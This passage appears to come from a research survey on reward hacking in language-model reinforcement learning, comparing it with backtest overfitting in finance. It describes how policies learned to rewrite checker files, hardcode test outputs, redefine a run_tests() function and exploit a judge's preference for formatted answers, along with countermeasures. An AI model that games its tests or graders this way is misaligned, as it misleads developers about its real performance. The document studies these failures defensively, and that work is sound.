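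The starting share $h$ also depends on how the developer collects the attempts. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, expert iteration taught GPT-4o-mini more exploitation when the model had produced the highly rewarded outputs by reflecting on its earlier attempts.

### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) followed exploits from a filtered set of traces into reinforcement learning. In the Countdown game it uses, a player combines a few given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives two short files. One has the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other has a function that checks the answer. The model returns edited versions of both.

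The training reward is 1 if the returned checking function accepts the answer, while the intended reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. A model can therefore earn the training reward by solving the puzzle, by rewriting the checker so that it accepts anything, or by changing the target to a number it has already reached. Because the intended reward can be computed with simple arithmetic, the researchers could count the exploits exactly.

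They collected about 16,000 traces from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were exploits. The model occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Nearly all its honest attempts passed, so the filter hardly changed the share of exploits. On harder puzzles the share would have been higher, because the model would have failed to find a solution more often and fewer honest traces would have passed.

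Khalifa and colleagues first ran GRPO on eight small open models without the traces. Two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the checker. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on the traces and ran GRPO again. All six started with exploit rates near zero. Within 100 steps, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began to exploit the checker, and their exploit rates later peaked at 80–90%. They also solved fewer puzzles honestly than before.

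Khalifa and colleagues write at one point that all the models learned the exploit, but their results don't support this. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Gupta and Joshi count two of the six models as having learned to hack, which seems fairer.

The best evidence that the traces caused the exploitation comes from a further run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploits from the traces, which amounts to filtering on the intended reward, and left the reinforcement learning unchanged. The model could still have rewritten the checker, but its exploit rate stayed near zero, compared with a final rate of 96% when the exploits were left in. It also solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than in any other condition. The researchers tested this remedy on only one model, the most susceptible of those they studied.

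The form of the exploit also suggests that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned it from the traces. It almost always rewrote the checker, which is how o4-mini had cheated, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered exploitation by itself during reinforcement learning, always changed the target.

Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of exploits in sets of 2,000 traces. Llama-3.2-3B, whose exploit rate had stayed below 20% after training on the original traces, reached about 80% whether exploits made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the set. The 5% set contained only 100 exploits, fewer than the original set, so the share seems to matter more than the number. The comparison is imperfect because the original set was nearly eight times as large and gave the model more training overall. A pass filter also increases the share of exploits when the tasks are hard.

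For Qwen2.5-3B, the rate levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set and at 45–52% with the others. It had reached about 60% without any traces. A set that is 95% honest may therefore protect a model that would otherwise find the exploit, presumably by teaching it to solve the puzzles.

A later study, *Right in the Right Way* (2026), used the same environment with a set of demonstrations, 10% of which were exploits. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the training reward quickly taught the model to exploit the checker. The study's method adds a second reward, learned from the demonstrations during training. This method led to very little exploitation and nearly matched the accuracy of training on the intended reward. The second reward probably helped because most of the demonstrations were honest, so a policy that cheated constantly didn't resemble them. The study cautions that the method won't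 always prevent hacking.

Filtering on the intended reward is easy in Countdown-Code because the puzzles take one line of code to check. Most tasks have no such check, but the developer filters a fixed set of traces only once, so each trace can be inspected more slowly and carefully than every rollout in training could be. Some environments also allow a simpler check. Khalifa and colleagues point out that every exploit in their environment requires tampering with a file, so comparing the files with the originals catches it without anyone knowing the solution. They propose using this comparison to penalize exploits during reinforcement learning, but it would work equally well for screening traces.

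### Honest answers to a prompt that encouraged exploits

Filtering on the intended reward removes every exploit from the training set, but it may not remove the tendency to exploit. The forum post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) describes how training a model only on honest answers made it exploit its tests more often.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems together with their test cases. One test in each problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by special-casing, which means returning a fixed value for the incorrect test's input. A system prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, and the model special-cased in 28% of its answers. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining exploits with a judge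 model and by hand, which left 146 answers.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the 146 answers with the system prompt removed. On new problems of the same kind, the model special-cased more often than before training. When they trained it on honest answers and kept the system prompt, the rate fell.

The researchers attribute the increase to the reasoning that comes before each answer. In one example, the model must write a function that returns the largest of three numbers. It notices that a test expects 10 although one of the numbers is 30, and it plans to return the first number in some cases to satisfy the tests. But it then writes a correct function. The filter keeps the response because the final answer is honest, and fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the plan along with the answer. Since the instruction that prompted the plan has been removed, the model learns to think about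 special-casing without being asked.

Readers questioned how typical such examples were. The researchers drew ten answers at random and judged two clearly suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. In the whole set, 50% of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as incorrect. Half the training data therefore had no visible connection to the tests. This makes the size of the effect more surprising but doesn't rule out the explanation.

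Another objection was that the filter might have missed some exploits, since judge models make mistakes. The researchers' reply seems convincing. They said the set was small enough to inspect much of it by hand. They had also searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test", and removed two or three special-cased programs that the judge had missed. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model picks one of two programs, so no judge is needed.

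One reader suggested that the selection itself caused the effect. Some problems offer little opportunity to special-case. If the filter removed most answers to the other problems, many of the remaining answers would be ones in which the model talked about special-casing but had no good way to do it. This would be survivorship bias in the strict sense. The researchers replied that they had sampled ten answers per problem, so they could often find an honest one even where the model usually cheated. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the filter still drops a problem if all ten answers are exploits.

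Another complaint was about the post's most striking comparison, that training on honest answers without the system prompt produced nearly as much exploitation as ordinary training on exploits alone. The ordinary training kept the system prompt that encouraged special-casing, so the model could have learned to do it only when told to. The complaint is fair, and the comparison makes the honest answers look more harmful than they were. The main result isn't affected, because it compares the model before and after training.

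The researchers also considered subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from the outputs of a closely related model even when the text has no apparent connection to the trait. To test for it, they trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. Afterwards, GPT-4o exploited the tests more often, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high exploit rates, did so less often. In every model, training without the system prompt led to more exploitation than training with it. They conclude that subliminal learning can't fully explain the effect, though it may have added to it in GPT-4o-mini.

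A more direct test would be to delete the reasoning and train on the programs alone. If the reasoning is responsible, the increase should disappear. Several readers suggested this test, and the researchers agreed it would be valuable. The researchers confirmed the effect only on this coding task and its multiple-choice version, and they think the effect is almost certainly not why the most advanced models exploit their graders today.

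The result is compatible with the success of filtering in Countdown-Code. In that study, o4-mini was not told to cheat and did so only occasionally, so most of the traces left after filtering were probably ordinary attempts to solve a puzzle. GPT-4o-mini was given the prompt that encouraged cheating for all 146 of its answers, and the filter checked only the finished program. Countdown-Code was also a harder test of filtering, because the model then went through hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning with an exploitable checker, which would have amplified any remaining tendency to cheat.

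Removing a prompt before training is a known technique for making a model behave as though it still had a helpful instruction. If the original instruction heavily pressured the model to pass the tests, the same technique can teach it to act as though it were still under that pressure, even though every answer in the training set is correct. Checking the answers can't reveal this, so developers also need to record which prompt produced each trace.

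## Backtest overfitting: information extracted by repeated scoring

A backtest can use correctly dated prices for every fund that ever existed and still mislead, because researchers usually try many strategies on it and report only the best. Reinforcement learning also scores many attempts, so a policy could likewise fit luck or quirks in the scores.

### The best of many worthless strategies

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how much luck adds. They measured strategies by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those returns and expressed per year. A strategy without merit has a true Sharpe ratio of 0, but its measured ratio over one year of data varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1. If a researcher tests $N$ such strategies independently,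 the highest measured ratio is on average

$$E[\max_N] \approx z_1 + \gamma\,(z_2 - z_1)$$

Here $z_1$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $1/N$, and $z_2$ is the value it exceeds with probability $1/(eN)$, where $e \approx 2.718$. The weight $\gamma$ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. For 100 trials, $z_1$ is 2.33 and $z_2$ is 2.68, so the formula gives 2.33 + 0.577 × 0.35 ≈ 2.53. The best of 100 worthless strategies therefore lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With one year of data, its measured Sharpe ratio is about 2.5, which would impress most investors.

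The best of ten worthless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.57, and the best of 1,000 has about 3.26, so much of the inflation comes from the early trials. A longer history reduces the inflation, because the standard deviation of the measured ratio shrinks with the square root of the number of years. But Bailey and colleagues calculate that with five years of data, 45 independent trials are enough for the best worthless strategy to reach an expected ratio of 1. Setting aside part of the history as a final test doesn't help if the researcher goes back to it after each failure. Corrections such as the deflated Sharpe ratio need the number of trials, which researchers rarely report.

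Language models can now run the search themselves. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, had a model propose a trading strategy, look at its backtest and revise it, about a hundred times per run. All 16 runs without any correction ended with a strategy to report, but later data could not rule out a true Sharpe ratio of zero in any of them. Many of the trials were near copies of each other. Gençay's main estimate is that a hundred of them were equivalent to only 6 to 8 independent trials, and the best of that many is expected to be about 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations above the mean.

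Gençay then built a correction into the search. A strategy counted as a discovery only if its score exceeded a threshold equal to the standard deviation of all scores so far times the expected maximum from the formula above. With this rule, 36 of 37 runs ended without a discovery. But a search can lower the threshold by testing more strategies with average scores. After 100 trials, one more such strategy reduces the standard deviation by about 0.5% and raises the expected maximum by about 0.1%. Gençay reproduced the effect with scripted trials and proposed two remedies, a minimum value for the standard deviation and a threshold that cannot fall.

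### How scores reveal hidden answers

The formula assumes that the trials don't depend on each other's results. A searcher who uses each score to choose the next trial can inflate the result much further.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with machine learning competitions. Competitors submit predicted labels for a set of test cases, and the organiser publishes the share that is correct on a hidden subset. An attacker can climb the leaderboard without looking at the data at all:

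1. Submit many lists of random yes-or-no labels.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each case, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

If the hidden subset has 4,000 labels, a random list scores 50%, give or take about 0.8 points, and the kept lists average about 50.6%. Each kept list is right slightly more often than wrong, and a majority vote combines these small advantages. After 400 random lists, the vote gets about 57% of the hidden labels right. It still scores 50% on cases outside the hidden subset, because the scores contain no information about them. With $k$ submissions and $n$ hidden labels, the vote's advantage over 50% on the hidden subset grows roughly like $\sqrt{k/n}$.

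Honest researchers can do the same thing by accident. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains that when a team keeps changes that raise the score and drops those that lower it, the model comes to depend on the test data. The same can happen to a company that uses one internal benchmark to choose between versions of a system. Developers who pick training settings or checkpoints by their benchmark scores run the same risk, even if the training reward is flawless.

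Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst following a common routine. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the holdout set. Each selected attribute had an accidental correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels, but together the 500 raised the score by 13 points.

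### Giving away less with each score

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, through which the analyst queries the holdout set. When the analyst asks for a classifier's accuracy, the algorithm computes it on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two values are close, it returns the training value, which the analyst could have computed without it. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout value with some noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering once the budget is used up.

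The analyst learns much about the holdout set only when a result from the training set fails to hold there, and the budget limits how often that can happen. In the simulation, the reported accuracy stayed within about 0.04 of the truth. According to *The Generic Holdout*, a set of $n$ cases can support exponentially many questions if the analyst fixes them in advance. If the questions depend on earlier answers, the number is proportional to $n$ with plain answers and to $n^2$ with the reusable holdout.

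Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. A random list that happens to reach 50.6% usually gets no response, so the attacker can't tell it from a list at 49.4%. The worst error on the leaderboard grows at most like $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$, while on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. When Blum and Hardt applied the method to 1,785 real submissions from a competition with little overfitting, the rankings hardly changed, so the restriction seems to do little harm to honest competitors. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found the Ladder fairly robust to many submissions but possibly vulnerable to a participant with many accounts. Every new account starts without a previous best, which would explain the vulnerability.

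Dwork and colleagues also give a general bound that explains why it helps to publish less. If all the answers so far fit into $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ possible sequences of answers, so the chance that the next result is a fluke is at most $2^k$ times what it would be on fresh data. The Ladder keeps $k$ small by rarely publishing anything new.

A pass-or-fail reward carries up to one bit per rollout, so a training run with 10,000 rollouts could reveal up to 10,000 bits about the grader, at which point the bound guarantees nothing. Developers can't simply copy the Ladder either, because GRPO learns from differences between scores, and withholding most scores would also keep the policy from learning the intended skill. Reinforcement learning therefore requires repeated scoring, and the amount of harm this does depends on the grader's errors.

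### Random and systematic errors

A strategy that did well in 2008 by luck will do equally well every time a researcher runs it on 2008 data. A search can therefore find the strategy, but the luck disappears on new data. A grader's errors can be harder to exploit than this luck, or easier. If the grader flips some rewards at random each time, a policy can't learn to cause the flips. But a policy can learn to use a certain word if the grader accepts every answer that contains it, and the trick will also work on tasks the policy has never seen.

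In their survey, Gupta and Joshi call an error random if, among outputs that deserve the same reward, it is independent of the question and the response. They call it systematic if it depends on a property of the response, such as its format. For random errors, let $\rho^+$ be the probability that the grader accepts a wrong output and $\rho^-$ the probability that it rejects a right one. A right output then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one $\rho^+$, and the difference is

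$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

GRPO's advantages are relative, so the policy learns from $J$, the average reward for right outputs minus the average for wrong ones. If the grader flips 40% of rewards, right outputs earn 0.6 on average and wrong ones 0.4, so $J$ is 0.2. This signal is much weaker but still favors right outputs. In theory, a noisy grader slows learning if $J$ is positive, stops it if $J$ is 0, and makes the policy worse if $J$ is negative.

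One of the studies in the survey flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when trained on clean rewards. Each flip applied to every attempt at a question, so the policy could in principle have learned to answer the affected questions wrongly. But doing so would not have helped it on other questions, while the skill it learned from the unflipped questions did.

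Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but they found several exceptions:

- Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4.
- Flipping the rewards of whole groups up to a rate of 15% cost less than 2 points, but flipping only 10% of individual rollouts cost 3.0 to 4.7 points.
- With a fixed amount of training, a penalty for drifting from the starting model and no clipping, random flips cost between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.
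- At the same $J$, false positives did more damage than rejections of correct answers.

The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and these models can improve for reasons unrelated to the reward. In one study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. The same model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems after seeing the first 60% of each problem's text, which suggests that the test was in its training data. The 72.0% result comes from a different Qwen model, but a similar result on a newer test would be more convincing.

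Errors in the answer key can do more harm than random flips. When researchers replaced correct answers in the key with the model's own wrong answers, accuracy fell by 1.5 points if 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points if all of it was. These errors match mistakes the model already tends to make, so training reinforces them.

The survey's closest parallel to an overfitted backtest involves MBPP, a set of short programming problems with weak tests. The weak tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, while accuracy on held-out problems barely changed. The share of reward that came from false positives didn't grow over 800 steps, so the policy wasn't learning to produce them. The policy's skill was undamaged, but a developer who looked only at the training reward would have overestimated it, as an investor overestimates a strategy that got lucky in a backtest.

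A systematic error that the policy can trigger has a very different effect. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, a grader that also accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%.

### Rubric judges

Systematic errors are hard to avoid when the grader is a language model. For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, developers often write a rubric of weighted criteria for each prompt. A judge model checks which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

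In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. A panel of three stronger models also graded the responses, but its verdicts never affected training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on medical criteria 82.9% of the time, and the strong judge 92.1%.

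Every 25 steps, the researchers examined the criteria the judge had newly credited since the last check. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it, and calculated the share of new credits that were wrong, weighted by rubric weight. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on science prompts, with no upward trend.

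The measure is a share of new credits, so it would rise even if the policy weren't getting better at exploiting the judge. The policy would only have to run out of real improvements while the judge kept making mistakes at the same rate. But with the weak judge, the score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the judge's reward kept rising. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score improved until the end. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in the share of new credits under the weak judge on medical prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the exact figures could differ in another run.

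The judges often gave credit when a response met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or when it covered the right topic without making the required claim. The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same. A better judge therefore seems to have fewer of the same weaknesses.

A strong judge also can't repair a bad rubric. After a policy was trained with the strong judge on medical prompts, the panel using the rubric preferred it to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and only about 9% rewarded being correct or leaving things out. The judge applied the rubric fairly well, and the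 fault was in what the developers had asked it to reward.

This pattern predates rubric judges. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied reward models, which learn to predict how people would rate a response. As a policy trained against such a model, the true quality of its responses rose and then fell, while the predicted rating kept rising.

### Scoring a different part of the rubric each time

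*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed rubric is easy to exploit because a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward at every step. Many criteria, such as "well-organized", also recur across prompts. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%.

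Their remedy is to ignore a random subset of each rubric's criteria, typically 30% or 50%, when calculating the reward. The ignored criteria change at every step but are the same for all rollouts in a group, because GRPO could not sensibly compare rollouts scored on different criteria.

For a rollout, let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ the difference between its result on that criterion and the group's average. Before GRPO standardises the rewards, the rollout's lead over its group is $\sum_k w_k \delta_k$. If each criterion drops out with probability $f$, the average lead shrinks by the factor $1-f$, and its variance is

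$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2$$

Suppose one rollout leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With $f = 0.5$, both have an average lead of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The method therefore adds the most noise to rewards that depend on a single criterion, as rewards from a narrow trick often do. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition rather than a proven mechanism.

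Late in training, the method raised the average score from the stronger judge by up to 3 points on the medical benchmark and up to 7 on the science benchmark. Peak scores were about the same with and without it, so the benefit came from a smaller decline after the peak. On science prompts, the 8-billion-parameter policy fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria missing. In the medical test, dropping 60% of the criteria was worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left.

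The smaller decline fits the mathematics. Thresholdout has a budget and eventually stops answering queries, whereas Rubric Dropout keeps scoring throughout training. Its noise averages out over many steps, so training still reinforces a trick that raises the average reward. Rubric Dropout only delays the decline, which is useful if developers stop training before it starts.

Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each is dropped independently half the time, all three are missing in only 12.5% of cases. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together, which removes the request half the time, and this improved the results further. It isn't clear that either version would stop a trick that raises the judge's scores on every criterion, because the trick would still work on the remaining criteria.

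### A judge's quirk found by trial

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes such a trick, which Su found by accident. In a project on teaching models when not to answer, Su trained each of four models with four different mixes of rewards, for 16 runs in all. In one run, Qwen3-4B was trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o judged its answers against the correct ones. Nothing unusual happened for about 400 steps, but within the next few hundred, the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted rose from about 30% to 95%. On SimpleQA, a second set of factual questions not used in training, it rose from about 5% to 95%.

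The policy had not learned the facts. In a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the responses, but only 6.7% contained the correct answer. Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the peak in the training curve, but the gap between acceptance and correctness is large either way. The accepted responses had headings, bullet points, bold text and invented sections called "Key context". GPT-4o graded the same responses five times and gave at least 95% of them the same verdict every time, so random error in the judge can't explain the gap.

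Su then asked GPT-4o to add this kind of structure to the other models' answers without changing their content. Their SimpleQA scores rose by about 11 to 12 points, which suggests that the judge favours structured answers in general. The reformatting model could also have added some correct facts, and Su reports no check for this. Su writes that the policy that had found the trick barely gained from reformatting because its answers were already in the ideal style. But in the first test its SimpleQA score rose by 10 points, nearly as much as the others, and only its HotpotQA score fell. A second test with a different reformatting model supports the claim better, since the policy lost points on both question sets.

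After this run, Su replaced the judge's long instructions with a short question about whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the problem since. This is weak evidence that the new instructions fixed it, because 15 of the 16 original runs didn't have the problem either. If each run has a 1 in 16 chance of developing the problem, another 16 runs would all be free of it about a third of the time, even with the old instructions.

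This case is hard to place among the four kinds of leak because the policy acquired grader-internal information through repeated scoring. The policy never had access to the judge's instructions or code. It produced answers in different styles, and the scores gradually reinforced the style that the judge happened to score higher, just as a search over trading strategies settles on whichever one suited a particular stretch of history. By the end, the policy's weights contained the information that GPT-4o with these instructions tends to accept well-formatted wrong answers.

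An overfitted trading strategy fails on new data, but the formatting trick worked just as well on SimpleQA, because the questions were new but the judge was the same. New questions therefore didn't expose the trick, and Su found it only by checking the answers without using the judge.

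## Information about the grader itself

A policy needs many scored attempts to learn a judge's tendencies by trial and error. It can get similar information much faster if the prompt contains the answer key, if the policy can open the test files, or if its training data includes documents that describe how graders fail.

Information about the grader can include the solution, such as a reference program, or only details of the scoring, such as the name of a test function or a judge's tendency to give higher scores to answers with headings.

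If a developer replaces the grader with a different one that is just as strict, a leaked correct answer still earns the reward because it is correct. Knowing the name of the old test function no longer helps. A second grader can therefore expose tricks that depend on how the first one scores, but not copied answers.

### Why finance has no close equivalent

Look-ahead bias, survivorship bias and backtest overfitting are mistakes in how an analyst assembles or reuses historical data. A live market has no answer key, because tomorrow's prices don't exist yet. A historical backtest does contain the later prices, and a strategy that uses them has look-ahead bias. The person who runs a backtest is usually the person it misleads, so they have a reason to find the error, whereas a policy in training loses nothing when the grader is wrong.

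Trading on inside information resembles using a leaked correct answer, but it involves nothing like a trick that makes a wrong answer pass. An executive who buys shares before a takeover is announced has information that other traders lack, much as a policy with the answer key does. The executive's profit is real because the shares do rise. The executive knows something about the company and has found no weakness in how the market calculates profits.

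A published rating formula is a closer comparison. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies published the models they used to rate securities built from mortgages, and banks designed securities that only just qualified for the top rating. Such a security could satisfy the formula without being safe. However, the banks learned the formula legitimately, since it was public, and they couldn't edit the agencies' software, whereas a coding agent can sometimes edit its tests. Defaults also eventually exposed the bad ratings, but in a training run the score is final unless somebody checks the outputs another way.

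### Answers in the prompt

The most direct leak is a prompt that contains the rewarded answer. The policy then only has to recognise the answer and copy it to get the reward.

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues' *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) measured how thoroughly a model learns to do this. They followed a design from Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and trained Llama 3.1 8B on 4,210 multiple-choice questions. In 90% of the questions, a cue pointed to a wrong answer and the grader rewarded only that answer. The rest had no cue, and the grader rewarded the correct answer.

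The share of answers that followed the cue rose from about 10% before training to over 99% afterwards, averaged over five types of cue. The researchers counted an answer as following the cue only if it changed when they moved the cue to a different option. Accuracy on questions without a cue fell from 73% to about 65%.

Some of the cues looked like leaks, such as a block of metadata with an answer field, or a Python function that appeared to check the answer. Others had no visible connection to the grader, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. The policy learned to follow all of them. Evidently, a cue can give the policy information about the grader just by predicting the reward, even if nothing in the prompt links the cue to the grader.

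Before the reinforcement learning, Turpin and colleagues also tried training the model to ignore cues. This reduced the share of cue-following answers to 2.5%, but reinforcement learning raised it above 99% again.

In the environment that produced these rates, an honest answer earned nothing on nine questions out of ten, so the policy could earn little reward without copying. Most real leaks reveal the correct answer, so honest work also earns the reward and copying is only easier. The mathematics environment that disguised the correct answer as a problem's ID number is more realistic in this respect. Wang and colleagues found that a policy learned to copy the answer there even when only about 25% of the questions contained it.

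They also made the leaked answer harder to read, for instance by replacing 12 with 3×3+3. Policies took longer to learn the exploit when the answer took more steps to decode, but with up to three steps, they all eventually earned close to the maximum reward.

A model can also learn to follow a cue when doing so earns less reward than the correct answer. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to answer patients' medical questions. Each question ended by suggesting a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model received a reward of 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. Training with the 0.5 reward made the model follow wrong suggestions about 22 percentage points more often than training without it.

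Wong and colleagues call agreeing with the patient a suboptimal strategy, since a correct answer earns twice as much as agreeing with a wrong suggestion. But Qwen3-4B initially answered only about a quarter of these questions correctly. A policy that always agreed would average 0.75, because it would earn 1 on the half of the questions with correct suggestions and 0.5 on the rest. Agreeing is therefore the better strategy for a weak policy until it learns more medicine.

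A model can exploit such a leak without any change to its weights. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* tested questions with a hint, a fake validation function that returned "true" for one particular letter. Another language model, instructed to look for exploits, repeatedly rewrote the system prompt to raise the reward. The paper reports that the best prompt told the model to choose the function's letter whatever the facts, and the model did so on 98% of the questions with the hint. The average training reward was 0.90, while the intended reward was 0.38.

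### Tests and solutions in the workspace

Coding agents work in a folder of files, so they may be able to reach leaked information with a single command. If the folder contains a finished solution, the policy can find and copy it, as the policy in the Maco-RL run did with leftover copies of finished code. The copied program can be entirely correct, as can code copied from later commits in a project's Git history.

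Exploiting the grader takes more work if the folder contains only tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for already trained coding agents, gives each agent a problem, a blank solution file, a list of test cases and a script that runs them. The agent may read and edit all four files. It can cheat by copying the expected outputs into its program, by writing a program that looks them up in the test file when it runs, or by changing the test script. The benchmark also withholds a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. A program that only reproduces the visible outputs should fail on these.

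The same exploit can earn a reward in training. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes an environment in which a model is rewarded for repairing a faulty program so that it passes tests the model can see. The model can earn the reward without repairing anything by submitting a table that maps each test input to its expected output. The researchers built the environment partly to catch policies that submit such a table while their written reasoning describes a genuine repair.

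But visible tests aren't always a leak. Programmers often receive tests with an assignment, because an example shows the required output more clearly than a description. The designer can keep that benefit by showing some tests and scoring on others. The visible tests then still clarify the task, but memorising their outputs earns a policy no reward.

The wording of the task can make this distinction harder to apply. The prompt in one *SimHack* (2026) environment is for "the most minimalist" code that should pass the examples shown, and any program that passes them gets full reward. The study counts a program that passes only the examples as an exploit. But a program that returns the listed outputs arguably follows the prompt, so whether it is an exploit depends on what the designer intended but didn't write down.

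Designers can also withhold the grader's files until the policy has finished. *sudo L7* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can do the work of senior engineers, copies the rubric into the agent's container only after the agent's turn ends. It removes the project's earlier history and restricts network access. Before grading, it stops any processes the agent left running, since they could read or change files that arrive later.

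The grade comes directly from the grading program because the agent could have altered a results file. The grader receives the test output along with the agent's changes, so it can detect whether the agent rewrote the tests. These measures stop the agent from interfering with the grading, while supplying the rubric late keeps information from the agent.

### A test function the policy can replace

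A policy may need very little information to exploit its grader if it can also interfere with the grading. The coding environment built by Wong and colleagues reveals only the name of the grading function. Each prompt contains a LeetCode programming problem and a note that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". The policy can't see the function or the tests.

In Python, defining a function under an existing name replaces the old one. If the policy's submission includes its own run_tests(), the environment calls that version and never runs the real tests. The policy earns 0.5 for code that compiles and another 3 for passing the tests, so a successful exploit earns 3.5, the same as a correct solution.

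In the first version of this environment, Qwen3-4B exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of its answers before training. After 200 steps of GRPO, it exploited the loophole in about 79% of its answers to test problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly and replaced the test function anyway. Replacing the function earned no extra reward in those cases, but GRPO reinforces every part of a rewarded answer. A policy trained without the loophole almost never used the exploit.

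Wong and colleagues later trained for 400 steps and ran each experiment ten times, with the training problems in a different order each time. They counted a run as hacking if exploits outnumbered correct answers or if correct answers had nearly disappeared. Without a countermeasure, all ten runs ended in hacking.

Some of the replacement functions were empty. Others printed results without checking them, ran only the easiest examples, or contained wrong expected values that matched the output of the policy's wrong program. For the final tests, the researchers changed the function's name so that a policy couldn't succeed just by repeating the name it had seen in training.

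Some of the behaviour may have occurred because the model misunderstood the prompt and thought it was supposed to write the test function. In a single run of the first version with a more detailed prompt, meant to rule out this misunderstanding, the policy exploited the loophole only about 21% of the time. But confusion can't explain why the behaviour went from rare to common during training. The reward reinforced the replacements, even if the first ones were accidents.

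Hacking was also less common when the problems were easier. Qwen3-4B initially solved about 20% of the standard training set. On an easier set, where it started at 49%, only 60% of the unmonitored runs ended in hacking, and when hacking occurred, it began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps changed the results very little, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some hacking rather than just delayed it.

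### Stopping the policy from replacing the tests

The simplest fix is to define the test function after loading the policy's code, or to run the tests where that code can't reach them. But developers can only close loopholes they know about, so researchers have also used this environment to compare more general countermeasures.

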